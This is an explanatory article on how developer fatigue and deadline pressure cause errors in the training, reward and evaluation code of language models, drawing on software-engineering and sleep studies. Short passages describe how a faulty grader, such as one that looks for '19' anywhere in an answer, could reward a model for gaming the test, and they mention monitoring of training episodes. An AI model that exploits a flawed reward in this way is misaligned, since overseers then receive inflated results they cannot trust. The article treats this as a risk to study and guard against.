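# Developer fatigue, deadline pressure and errors in safety-critical machine-learning code

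## The code that AI safety depends on

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, is made using other programs. Some gather text and adjust the model until it predicts that text well. Others give the model tasks and score its attempts, or test the finished model and produce the figures managers read before deciding whether to release it. People write and maintain this code, often while working toward a release date, and make mistakes. Such a mistake can make a model misbehave long after the faulty program has finished running.

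Tiredness and haste are obvious possible causes of errors in safety-critical machine-learning code. The question of whether tired or hurried programmers make more errors is easily confused with the question of whether tiredness or hurry caused the particular errors that AI companies have disclosed. Both questions depend on what the code does, and a toy model is small enough to follow from start to finish.

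### One small model, from data to test score

A *training pipeline* is the code that prepares data, runs training and saves the resulting model. Nanochat, a teaching project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small version with the main parts. The software developer Simon Willison puts it at around 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python.

The pipeline starts with text, by default about 24 gigabytes of educational web pages, which the code cuts into short pieces called tokens. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training code compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the mismatch. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A further stage applies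 the same procedure to about 568,000 examples, mostly conversations but also exam questions and school mathematics problems.

The last stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the code adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. Silberstein's *Reinforcement learning* reports the results of putting a 32-layer nanochat model through this stage. One task is a word problem about how many snakes, cats, parrots and dogs a boy named Frankie has, and the correct total is 19. The model writes several different answers to the problem. The *reward code*, which turns the model's output into a score, gives 1 to an answer that ends in the right number and 0 to any other.

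Suppose two answers out of five are right. The average reward is 0.4, and the code subtracts it from each reward, which leaves +0.6 for the right answers and −0.4 for the wrong ones. These differences are the advantages, and they enter the loss, which in simplified form is

L = −Σ Aᵢ log pᵢ

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to writing it. Lowering L makes the right answers likelier and the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Silberstein's run took 16 problems at a time with 16 answers to each, so 256 scored answers lay behind every adjustment. One pass through the 7,473 training problems comes to about 120,000 answers, and the run lasted an hour and three quarters. No person reads at that rate. For nearly all of those answers, the reward code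 was the only judge of whether the model had done well.

Each attempt at a task is an *episode*. Nanochat's problems need little beyond a question and a calculator, but commercial developers train models to repair software or fill in spreadsheets, which requires an *RL environment* that packages a task with its tools and scoring code. (Some developers use "environment" only for the tools and surroundings and count the task separately.) Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a failing test. The model can read and edit the files, and the *grader*, a program or second model that scores an output, runs the tests to see whether they now pass. One interviewee said that with a grader, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

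That is harder to meet than it looks, because a grader checks only what its developers built it to check. Nanochat's grader compares the final number and ignores the working, and Silberstein found one problem that the model got right for slightly wrong reasons. In larger models the working is often a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Developers or another program read this text for signs of what the model is doing. The choice of which parts of the output the reward code reads therefore has consequences, and it is easy to get wrong. Some graders cannot be simple comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts a scoring function, which returns a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with the older reward model, a second model that supplies the score.

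Testing a model requires its own code, called an *evaluation harness*, which gives the model test tasks, runs its answers and computes the result. Silberstein's harness paused training every 60 steps and gave the model 400 unseen problems, with eight tries at each. The share it solved on a single try rose from 6.75% to 19.5% by step 360 and then fell, so he kept the step-360 version as the finished model. Companies also use test scores to help decide which models to release, with more at stake.

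The score also depends on how the harness samples and combines answers. Before reinforcement learning, the same model had scored 13% on this kind of problem in a different test. That test took the model's single most probable answer, while the 6.75% came from answers sampled with some randomness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two common formulas for combining repeated attempts: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the chance that all k do. For a model that succeeds three times in four, with three attempts, the first formula yields about 98% and the second about 42%. A programmer who picks the wrong formula misinforms the company about its model, in a report that looks normal.

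### Why a defect here is a safety matter

Engineers usually call software safety-critical when its failure can injure someone, as with the software that controls a train's brakes. Training code doesn't act on the world directly, but it is safety-critical because of the model it produces. A *defect*, a mistake that makes code behave differently from what its developers intended, can do damage in two ways.

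An error in reward code can alter what the model learns. If nanochat's reward code looked for the characters "19" anywhere in the answer instead of comparing the final number, an answer of 190 would earn full marks, and so would a long list of numbers that included 19. Training would raise the probability of whatever earned the reward, so the model could learn to write lists of numbers. The optimisation would be working correctly towards what the code specified, as it did at OpenAI in 2019, when a sign error led a model to be trained towards the text its developers wanted it to avoid.

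Such an error can also hide a model's faults. If the evaluation harness used the same faulty comparison, the test score would rise along with the reward, and the people deciding on a release would think the model had become better at arithmetic. That would be embarrassing for a skill like arithmetic, but worse for a test meant to detect deception, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

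Companies base safety judgements on results of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, splits the risk into the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would get past monitoring and security. The evidence for the first part includes an audit of the model's behaviour, monitoring of its training episodes and a check of the environments for faulty rewards. Much of this evidence depends on code. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it judged not to pose significant safety risks in a model of that ability.

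### Crashes and silent errors

How much harm a defect can do depends a good deal on whether anyone notices it. The heart of a training program written with PyTorch, a widely used software library, can be as short as this:

```
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The first line computes the gradients, which determine which way and how strongly to move each weight. The second line moves the weights. The third clears the gradients so that they don't carry over to the next batch of data.

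If a tired programmer types `optimizer.stpe()` in the second line, Python stops and prints an error message with the line number, and the typo takes a minute to fix. Leaving out the third line causes no error message, and the program still runs to the end and saves a model. But PyTorch adds new gradients to whatever is already stored, so the hundredth adjustment uses the sum of a hundred batches' gradients, ninety-nine of which were computed for weights the model no longer has. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, list this omission among the mistakes real users have made.

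A *silent error* is a defect that causes no crash or warning, so the program seems to work. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts silent errors with exceptions, memory errors and endless hangs, which general-purpose tools can catch. For instance, a timer can expose a hang in any program. No similar tool works for silent errors in general, because catching one requires knowing the correct result, which differs from case to case.

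Engineers watch the loss curve most, but it is a poor guide here. A falling loss shows that the model is fitting the text it receives. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of a checking system at Amazon, points out that it does not show whether that was the right text, or whether the weights were correctly saved, reloaded and converted for use.

If a mistake made at two in the morning crashes the program, the programmer sees the error and loses some time. If it produces no error, someone has to look for it, and the people who would look may be working to the same deadline.

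### From a tired programmer to a released model

*Time pressure* is the sense that the time available is too short for the task. *Fatigue* is reduced mental performance from lost sleep, long hours or sustained effort. They often occur together before a release, but either can occur without the other. Either one leads to harm only if every step in a chain of events occurs.

| Link | Evidence that would establish it |
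|---|---|
| Pressure or fatigue leads to an error | Comparisons of people doing similar work rested and tired, or with and without a tight deadline, with a count of the defects |
| The error escapes detection | Test logs, review records and the history of changes to the code; trials in which engineers plant known defects and count how many their checks catch |
| The undetected error changes the model or falsifies a result | A second run with the defect repaired; failing that, the share of episodes or test items that it touched |
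| The changed model or false result has consequences | Records of the decisions that relied on it; the model's behaviour in use |

Good evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A laboratory experiment can show whether sleep-deprived programmers write worse code, but not whether a company's tests would have caught their mistakes. Some defects have no measurable effect, and a company that can identify the exact lines of a defect in its reward code may still not know how it affected the model. The clean way to find out is to train the model again without the defect, but a large training run is too expensive to repeat just for that.

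The remedies differ because each acts on a different link in the chain. Shorter hours act on the first link, automatic checks act on the second, and a rule against releasing a model based on only one test acts on the last. Any of them can prevent the harm on its own.

### Tracing one error to one tired person

Published accounts of incidents usually describe the defect, how long it lasted and what it affected, but not whether the developers were tired or rushed when they introduced it. A company's reputation for long hours is weak evidence that fatigue caused a particular defect, even if fatigue does cause errors in general.

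Knowing that a programmer was tired is only weak evidence that fatigue caused a particular error. Suppose tired programmers made 30% more errors than rested ones at the same work. Of every 130 errors by tired programmers, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that fatigue caused any given one is 30 in 130, or about 23%. If fatigue doubled the error rate, the chance would be one half. Both figures assume that the two groups are otherwise alike and that fatigue only ever adds errors. The chance is lower if we don't know whether the programmer was tired.

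Transport investigators have faced the same problem for decades and have a procedure for it. Miller (2011), in *Investigating the Possible Contribution of Fatigue to Pipeline Mishaps*, adapts a method of the US National Transportation Safety Board for use on physical pipelines. The investigator first asks whether the person was susceptible to fatigue. Signs of susceptibility include less than about 21 hours of good sleep in the preceding 72, more than 16 hours awake, and a mishap between about two and six in the morning. The investigator then asks whether the person's behaviour fitted fatigue, such as skipping parts of a task or fixing on one thing and missing something more important. The method allows a "reasonable probability" that fatigue contributed only if both answers are yes. Basacik (2018), in *Fatigue*, guidance for British railway investigators, adds the question of whether the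 person's actions were a factor in the incident at all.

This procedure works poorly for silent errors. Investigators can reconstruct a train driver's last three days from rosters, phone records and interviews within a week of a crash, but a missing line of code may come to light months after someone left it out, when nobody remembers how they slept. The code's history records when a change was saved, not how long the programmer had been awake, and someone who saves work at three in the morning may have got up at noon. The behavioural test does not discriminate well either, because forgetting `zero_grad()` looks like skipping part of a task, a sign of fatigue, but also like a well-rested beginner's mistake. Investigators may have to consider several people, since whoever approved the change missed the error too. Where an AI model wrote the line, only the approver's state of mind is in question.

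Companies write incident reports mainly to explain what broke and what they fixed, so a report that doesn't mention working hours isn't evidence that the developers were rested.

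## What deadline pressure does to software quality

Because researchers can rarely establish that haste caused a particular error, they compare many projects, or give some volunteers a reason to hurry and count the mistakes. These studies, which date back to the 1980s, used commercial software and student exercises, so applying their results to machine-learning code takes some inference. Most find that people under pressure work faster and produce worse software. A few careful studies found little or no harm, and the reasons their results differ help show when a deadline is dangerous.

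### How a deadline becomes a defect

Deadline pressure often begins with a bad estimate. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research, cites a finding that 60–80% of software projects run late. Managers often lack records of similar projects to estimate from, and in one company some engineers admitted basing their estimates on what they guessed managers and the customer wanted. Testing is the last stage before release, so if programming takes longer than planned and the release date doesn't move, testers have less time.

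Teams also save time by cutting back on *code review*, in which someone other than the author reads and approves a code change. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews of all kinds, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than named any other. Programmers at four companies stopped working in pairs near a release because they hoped to get more done alone. Developers in another study said they largely gave up refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and wrote fewer unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program.

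Copying code also saves time, and developers who feel severe pressure look more favourably on copying it from the internet when they shouldn't. At a telecom company, budget pressure prevented a company-wide solution to a technical problem, so at least 12 teams each added the same cheap patch. If a patch like that contains a mistake, developers have to find and fix it in at least 12 places.

With most of these savings, developers make as many mistakes as before but catch fewer of them. Suppose a team introduces 100 defects and its tests and reviews catch 90, so 10 reach users. If the team cuts back on testing and catches only 80, 20 reach users, twice as many as before, although the code was written no less carefully. The effect is worst for silent errors, because people look for them mainly during testing and review.

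### Austin's model of the shortcut

Programmers slip into some of these shortcuts without deciding to and take others knowingly. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) retells a case from Robert Austin of the Harvard Business School. A team installing software in a new factory knew that a failure there would be expensive. When the work ran late, the team met the deadline by taking a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system. By then, the team's role in the failure would be harder to see. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

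*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) uses game theory to work out when a developer who cares about quality would compromise it under deadline pressure. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model in full and then tests it.

Two developers work for one manager, who can see whether they are on time but not whether they have taken shortcuts. Each task has a probability p of having an unrealistic deadline, one that the developer can't meet with sound work. A developer with a realistic deadline does sound work and finishes on time. A developer with an unrealistic one must either do sound work and report a delay, or take a shortcut and appear to be on time. Neither developer knows the other's deadline.

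In Austin's model, a developer who is late while the colleague seems to be on time looks bad and takes a penalty of C. If both are late, neither stands out and there is no penalty. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, so each developer loses Q₁ if one of them took a shortcut and Q₂ if both did. In Austin's main case, C > Q₂ > Q₁.

Take a developer with an unrealistic deadline whose colleague would report a delay honestly. Reporting a delay costs C only if the colleague happens to have a realistic deadline, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. A shortcut costs Q₁ for certain. The shortcut therefore pays when

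(1 − p)C > Q₁, or equivalently p < 1 − Q₁/C

The 1 − p term has an odd effect. When unrealistic deadlines are more common, a developer has less to fear from admitting a delay, because the colleague is more likely to be late too.

Basten and colleagues used C = 4, Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 3, which put the threshold at p = 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the average penalty is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for reporting a delay and 2 for a shortcut, so both developers take shortcuts whenever they have to choose, and 40% of all tasks end in one. Their average penalty per task is then 1.44. It would be 0.96 if neither took shortcuts, but each gains by taking them while the other is honest. If 60% of deadlines are unrealistic, the average penalty for reporting a delay is only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, less than for a shortcut, so two developers who expect honesty from each other have no reason to take shortcuts.

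Managers worried about shortcuts usually add slack to the schedule, which lowers p, the share of tasks with unrealistic deadlines. With these numbers, lowering p from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the shortcuts, but a developer who still gets an unrealistic deadline has a stronger motive to hide it, because delays are now unusual and carry an average penalty of 3.2. Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.4 raises shortcuts from none to 40% of the company's tasks. Slack fully protects quality only if it removes all unrealistic deadlines.

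Austin advises managers to plan with estimates that include slack, but to give developers deadlines shorter than the best estimate, presented as goals that few people regularly meet. For a job that should take ten days, a manager might promise the customer the result in thirteen and ask the developer for it in seven. Missing the seven-day target would then be normal, so nobody would need to hide it.

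If one developer takes shortcuts, that developer will always seem to be on time, and with these numbers the other does better by taking them too, however common unrealistic deadlines are. A team in the habit of cutting corners could therefore keep doing so at p = 0.9. Austin assumes that the developers will settle on honesty once it is stable, because both prefer that outcome, but this doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The developers in the model also never work late or make innocent mistakes, so the model doesn't show what a run of seven-day deadlines would do to people who tried to meet them.

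### Two attempts to test the model

Basten and colleagues recruited students near the end of a software development course in Germany. In one experiment, 48 students played the game for money over 48 rounds, choosing between high and low quality without writing any code. In the other, 124 students built small web pages over 11 rounds. The model predicted that shortcuts would be common when 40% of deadlines were unrealistic and absent in every other condition.

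| Experiment | Deadlines meant to be unrealistic | Students who kept quality high when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Web pages | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Web pages | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Web pages | 70% | 63% | 27% |
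| Web pages | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Students became more honest about unrealistic deadlines as those became more common, much as Austin expected, though they needed a far higher rate than the model implies. In the game without coding, students in the 90% condition chose high quality almost every time in the second half, after changing partners. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure may turn out to be software engineering's "best friend".

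The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, does not support that. Shortcuts affect software users through their total number, and a higher rate of honesty can't reduce that total if the occasions for dishonesty grow faster. When the students had real pages to build, they took shortcuts on 26% of tasks in the 40% condition and on 36% in the 90% condition. The evidence for a trend towards honesty in that experiment is also weak. The trend is statistically significant if each decision counts as separate evidence, but not when Basten and colleagues compared pairs of students. The comparison of pairs is the fairer test because one student's decisions resemble one another.

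A more useful way to apply the model, which doesn't need unrealistic deadlines, is to reduce C, the penalty for being the one who is late, because the threshold depends on it. If a company reduced C from 4 to 1 and changed nothing else, a developer would lose less by reporting a delay than by taking a shortcut at any p below 1, whatever the colleague did. Basten and colleagues also suggest changing the penalties, for instance by rewarding people for quality instead of for meeting dates. A manager who wants to hear about problems in a training run before release could start by changing these penalties.

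### What the review of 102 papers found

Kuutila and colleagues went through 5,414 sources and kept 102. They excluded papers whose authors mentioned deadlines only as a possible explanation after the fact, which is sensible because people readily blame the schedule.

The papers define time pressure in two main ways. Some researchers treat it as a perception that time is scarce for the task, and others as a property of the project, usually the percentage cut from the planned schedule. The same project can count as pressured under one definition but not the other, because a team may feel calm on a shortened schedule or rushed on a generous one.

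Measures of deadline pressure are often crude. One early study asked project leaders whether deadline pressure had been higher than average, and another had people rate their projects from one to four. Others compared the time a team had estimated with the time the customer had agreed to. One researcher used how uneven the monthly workload was as a sign of pressure. More recently, researchers have tried heart and skin sensors and the emotional tone of written messages, but Kuutila and colleagues found no method that reliably detects time pressure within a single project.

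The main comparison uses only company data and experiments that measured outcomes, and excludes opinion surveys. In this comparison, pressure improved efficiency (less time or effort for the same work) in seven papers, improved it up to a point in two and reduced it in two. Nine papers point to a loss of quality and three to a gain. Two of the three gains are so small that they could easily be due to chance, and the third rests on a simple correlation that doesn't account for other differences between the projects.

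The nine-to-three count is less decisive than it sounds because Kuutila and colleagues counted the direction of each result whether or not it was statistically significant. That is reasonable, since many weak results pointing the same way can add up, but some of these are very weak. One of the nine losses comes from a study of projects at companies with unusually mature processes. If pressure had no effect, chance would still produce a difference that large about 40% of the time. A study of one company's maintenance work found no sign of more defects in its rushed projects.

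In a study of projects spread over several sites, Cataldo counted a build-up of tasks as time pressure and found that this was the most important source of errors. His statistical model estimated 47% more defects at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest. Langer and colleagues found that schedule pressure was associated with lower client satisfaction and higher costs, even after they allowed for project size.

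Another problem with company records is that defects can themselves cause deadline pressure. When a program reaches testing full of mistakes, repairs take a long time, the project falls behind, and everyone starts to hurry. Hurried projects will therefore have more defects than calm ones, even if the hurry did no harm. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who has to rush.

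Most of the formulas that companies use to forecast costs assume that a shorter schedule increases the total work, but most measurements show people working more efficiently under pressure. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that both may be right over different periods, because the time a team saves at first is spent later on repairs. A study that ends at the release date includes the time saved but not the later repairs.

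### An experiment that found little harm

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the more careful experiments. (Mäntylä also co-wrote the review.) The researchers gave 54 software engineering students in Finland a written specification of what a program should do, and asked them to design tests from it and list the mistakes in the specification. One session used a specification for a cash machine and the other used one for an online shop. Half the students worked under time pressure in the first session and half in the second. Not everyone attended both, so the experiment produced 97 observations.

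To create time pressure, the researchers multiplied each student's score by a number that fell by 0.02 for every minute used. A student who finished in 45 minutes kept the score unchanged, while one who took 85 minutes kept a fifth of it. This is better than a fixed time limit, which may not put pressure on fast workers and may make slow ones give up.

| Average per student | Under pressure | Without pressure |
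|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Mistakes found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test design score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test design score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

The hourly gains had a Cohen's d of 0.650 for finding mistakes and 1.279 for designing tests. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The quality of the tests hardly changed. The students under pressure found about 9% fewer mistakes overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

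The effect of time pressure on the number of mistakes found likely lay between a small gain and a medium-sized loss (d from 0.204 to −0.593), so the result doesn't show that pressure did no harm. Mäntylä and colleagues call it inconclusive. They didn't record how serious the missed mistakes were. Across all observations, students who spent longer tended to find more mistakes, and the researchers think pressure reduces the number found only by reducing the time spent looking.

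In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, testers with a time limit each found fewer defects but many more per hour, so several hurried testers could together find more than one unhurried tester for the same total effort. For a safety check, the higher hourly rate helps only if managers use the saved hours for more checking. A company that is late for a release normally doesn't, so more defects remain.

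Students in a classroom might not show the harm that occurs at work, for several reasons. Only 3.6% of the course points were at stake, and each session ended within a couple of hours, too soon for anyone to lose motivation or sleep. The students also couldn't skip the task, whereas a team at work can drop a whole round of tests. The web browser Firefox, for example, narrowed its regression testing (checks that old features still work) after moving to rapid releases. And a shortcut like the one at the factory causes no problems until months later, long after an experiment would have ended.

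The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. The students had to find as many things as possible, and missing one mattered little. Mäntylä and colleagues contrast this with work that needs a single correct answer, and give programming an encryption algorithm as an example of a task poorly suited to time pressure. Writing reward code is similar, because one wrong comparison can affect every answer the model gives in training.

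Experience may also make a difference. Students who had worked in the software industry found slightly more mistakes under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while students without industry experience found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). This contrast was suggestive but not statistically significant. If it is real, deadlines do the most damage when inexperienced people do the checking.

### Low estimates and the U-shaped curve

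A manager can create pressure without setting a deadline by telling someone that a job should be quick. *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2001) tested this with programming tasks. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, people who expected to need little time spent less effort and made more errors. This is the expected trade of quality for speed, observed in actual programming, but the study had only ten participants. The method also controls pressure only loosely, since people can ignore a low estimate when finishing early has no benefit for them.

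A popular view, which goes back to the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, holds that moderate pressure is best. The law states that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. On this view, people under too little pressure fill the time with extras nobody asked for, while people under too much become exhausted and have to redo their work. A graph of project time against pressure would then be U-shaped.

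Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, studied one technology firm's projects from 1984 to 1994. They measured pressure as the percentage management cut from the team's own estimate. As pressure rose, project time and effort fell to a minimum and then increased. Projects finished soonest with a 55% cut, which gave a team that asked for 100 days only 45, and took the least effort with a 74% cut. Pressure had no significant effect on the number of defects found in testing.

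Those percentages are too unreliable to use for setting schedules. The sample was small, and only one of the two statistical methods that Nan and colleagues tried showed the curve for effort. An ideal cut of more than half may simply mean that the teams had asked for far more time than they needed.

Nan and Harter (2009) revisited the question in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, using 66 projects from a much larger firm. They found a U-shaped effect for budget pressure, where the customer pays for less work than the team thinks necessary. They found no significant curve for schedule pressure, though people often cite the paper for one. The missing curve surprised Nan and Harter, who suspected that clients' involvement in the projects had eroded the benefits of schedule pressure.

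The curves in both papers describe project duration and effort, not defects, so they are not evidence that moderate pressure produces the best software.

### The pressure that does most harm

The effect of time pressure seems to depend a good deal on the type of code. At one telecom company, staff chose time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects. The share was 70% for algorithm defects, where the code carries out a calculation wrongly or inefficiently, and 17% for missing or wrong features. These are judgements in hindsight, and programmers may prefer blaming the schedule to admitting that they didn't understand a calculation. But an experiment with database queries, which also demand exact logic, supports them. Participants given less time were no quicker, and they got significantly fewer of the simpler queries right.

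Much of a training pipeline is code in which algorithm defects can go unnoticed, because the program still produces a number. Examples include a wrong sign in a loss function and a formula that combines test attempts incorrectly. A missing feature is usually easy to notice, because someone tries to use it and can't.

Researchers also distinguish between two ways people experience pressure: challenge pressure, such as a team's sense that finishing on time is important, and hindrance pressure, such as a schedule nobody believes in or constant switching between tasks. *What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020), a summary for practitioners, lists this distinction among several theories that can explain the effects of time pressure. The distinction is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from asking people how they felt, and people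 whose project went well may remember the pressure as stimulating. One survey found better decisions under challenge pressure and no effect from hindrance pressure.

The checks a team is free to skip probably matter more than how the team feels. In *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, Agrawal and Chari (2007) studied 37 projects in four organisations with the highest rating for well-defined, closely managed development. They found that such processes weakened the effect of most factors that researchers had linked to quality, which may be why pressure had so slight an effect in their data. If code cannot be released until the tests have run and a colleague has read it, a late project ships late, but if those steps are only a habit, the team skips them to meet the deadline.

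Rest between deadlines helps as well. One large software company followed several weeks of development with a period in which all coding stopped and nobody had assigned tasks. Its teams kept to their schedules better afterwards. In *Under Pressure*, a computer simulation study, both very long deadline cycles and monthly ones caused large swings in pressure and gave poorer quality than cycles of two to three months. Real teams may behave differently, but the result suggests that frequent small deadlines can do harm.

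The evidence that deadlines harm software quality is thus strongest when the date is fixed, the work is exacting, the team can skip its own checks, and admitting a delay has bad consequences. A short push on a simple task, with the checks left in place, probably does little damage. Few of these studies followed people long enough to show what happens when the push lasts for weeks and they start working at night to make up the time.

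## What lost sleep and long hours do to programmers

A *crunch* is a stretch of weeks or months of heavy overtime before a release, and programmers usually lose some sleep to the extra hours. Scientists have learned a good deal from laboratory studies about how lost sleep affects people, and hospitals have tried shorter shifts and counted the errors. The evidence on programmers is thinner, consisting mainly of one experiment with 45 students, some surveys, and the time stamps on several hundred thousand code changes.

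### Which abilities suffer

Lost sleep harms steady attention most reliably. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, researchers gave volunteers the same tests over several days of shortened sleep and then through a night with none. One test measured how fast the volunteers responded to a signal that came at unpredictable moments. The slowest tenth of their responses became slower under both kinds of sleep loss, and attention suffered more than higher mental functions did. Programmers need steady attention for dull checks, such as reading a long code change line by line or confirming that a training loop clears its gradients.

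Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Programmers rely on it to remember what each variable contains, or whether a higher number means better or worse at a given point in a calculation. Laboratory results on how sleep loss affects it are mixed. *The Common Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Human Long-Term Memory*, a review, lists two studies in which people who had missed a night's sleep were less accurate at remembering letters over a short delay, and a study of 44 people that used colours and found no difference.

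Interruptions make the memory problem worse. MSUToday (2018) describes Michigan State University research in which sleep-deprived people had trouble picking up a task where they had left off. A tired engineer who answers a message while editing a reward function can resume in the wrong place and leave the edit half finished.

Debugging also depends on the ability to give up a wrong idea about the cause, which psychologists call cognitive flexibility. In one common test of it, people work out a rule for sorting cards, and the examiner then changes the rule without telling them. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies. Eight found that sleep loss reduced flexibility, six found no significant effect and two found a temporary improvement. The reviewers conclude that a whole night without sleep consistently harms flexibility,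 while the effect of short nights is unclear. But one study in their table found no significant change in students who stayed awake for 24 hours, and 25 adults in another did better after a sleepless night, perhaps because they had already taken the test once.

Sleep loss seems to impair learning from results more than reasoning. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reports that logical reasoning holds up fairly well in most studies. But in a card game, sleep-deprived players are worse at learning from wins and losses which decks to choose. Short nights may have a related effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that people on restricted sleep favor whatever was rewarded most recently and make less effort to combine results over many trials.

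None of these laboratory tasks involved code, but if programmers are similar, a tired engineer could follow the algebra of a loss function correctly and still keep adjusting the same setting after repeated runs have shown that the fault lies elsewhere.

### An experiment with one sleepless night

In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) tested programmers directly. They invited 95 final-year computer science students at the University of Basilicata in Italy to an optional exercise, and 45 agreed. Twenty-three of them volunteered to stay up the night before, and the other 22 slept as usual, for an average of six and a half hours.

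The students all started the same 90-minute task at nine in the morning. They had to write a Java program that translates English into Pig Latin, a word game in which "hello" becomes "ellohay". The instructions listed eight increasingly difficult requirements, ending with capital letters and punctuation. The students were supposed to use test-first development, in which a programmer writes a test that fails and then writes the code to make it pass. Fucci and colleagues scored each program with 13 checks that the students never saw.

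The researchers couldn't watch the students all night, so they used a reaction test to check who had stayed awake. For ten minutes, the student presses a key whenever a symbol appears on the screen. Missed symbols and slow responses are signs of microsleeps, very short periods of a sleeplike state. Each student in the sleepless group took the test once when rested and again on the morning of the experiment. Eight of them did better on at least one of the test's five measures after their supposedly sleepless night, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis, leaving 15 students in the group.

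| Average per student | Slept (22) | Awake all night (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden checks passed | 28.6% | 14.4% |
| Development activities recorded | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Share of activities that followed the test-first method | 45% | 25% |

Making three comparisons raises the odds of finding at least one difference by chance, so Fucci and colleagues required a p-value below 0.016 for each, a stricter threshold than usual. Only the difference in checks passed met it (p = 0.005). The other two differences (p = 0.035 and p = 0.046) were in the same direction but could more easily have arisen by chance.

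Leaving out eight people for reacting too well made hardly any difference to the result, although it could have exaggerated the harm by removing those who coped best. With them included, the 23 students in the sleepless group together passed 15.1% of the checks.

Fucci and colleagues report that code quality fell by half among the sleepless developers. The share of checks passed did halve, but it started low, since even the rested students failed most of the checks. The researchers also write that sleepless developers' code was about 50% more likely not to meet the specification, which doesn't follow from their figures. The share of failed checks rose from 71% to 86%, an increase of about a fifth.

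A failed check may also mean that the student never got to that requirement. Six of the sleepless students and one of the rested ones completed no development activity that the recording software could recognise. Some of the lost quality was therefore work not done, which is easy to see the next day. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers found that the sleepless students made about 54% more edits to correct syntax errors. Those errors are also easy to see, because the program won't compile until someone fixes them. The experiment is good evidence that a sleepless night makes novices much less able to produce working code, but it provides little direct evidence on silent errors.

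### Who the students were, and how tired

Fucci and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment because the students chose their own groups. University rules and the law prevented the researchers from paying students or making anyone go without sleep. The two groups had similar experience and almost the same average grades, but the sleepless group was about two years older. People who often manage on little sleep may have been more willing to volunteer to stay up, which would make the measured harm too small. But everyone knew the study was about sleep, and a student who has stayed up all night may expect to do badly and try less hard. One of the sleepless students wrote afterwards, "I easily had doubts about pieces of code which I would otherwise grasp."

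The sleepless students were also less deprived than the label suggests. They reported being awake for an average of 20.7 hours, with a median of 18. Someone who had been awake for 18 hours at nine in the morning would have woken at three the previous afternoon. Students who had been awake longer tended to do worse, but the trend was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

The students had worked as professional programmers for an average of six months, and most rated themselves as inexperienced at testing. Experienced engineers may cope better, or they may take on harder problems and lose more, but this experiment can't show which. It also covered only one night without sleep, while people in a crunch are more likely to sleep five or six hours a night for weeks. Fucci and colleagues cite medical evidence that several nights of less than five hours can do as much damage as one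 night with none, but they did not test this with programmers.

### Short nights over weeks and months

Developers say that fatigue is common. For *Characterizing and predicting mental fatigue during programming tasks* (Sarkar and Parnin, 2017), 311 software developers rated their own fatigue and described a recent time when they were tired while programming. Of these developers, 66% reported severe problems with fatigue and 59% reported frequent problems. The effects they described included lower motivation and more difficulty with mentally demanding tasks. According to Fucci and colleagues, the developers also reported logical mistakes that led to bugs, and named sleepiness as one of the main causes of their fatigue.

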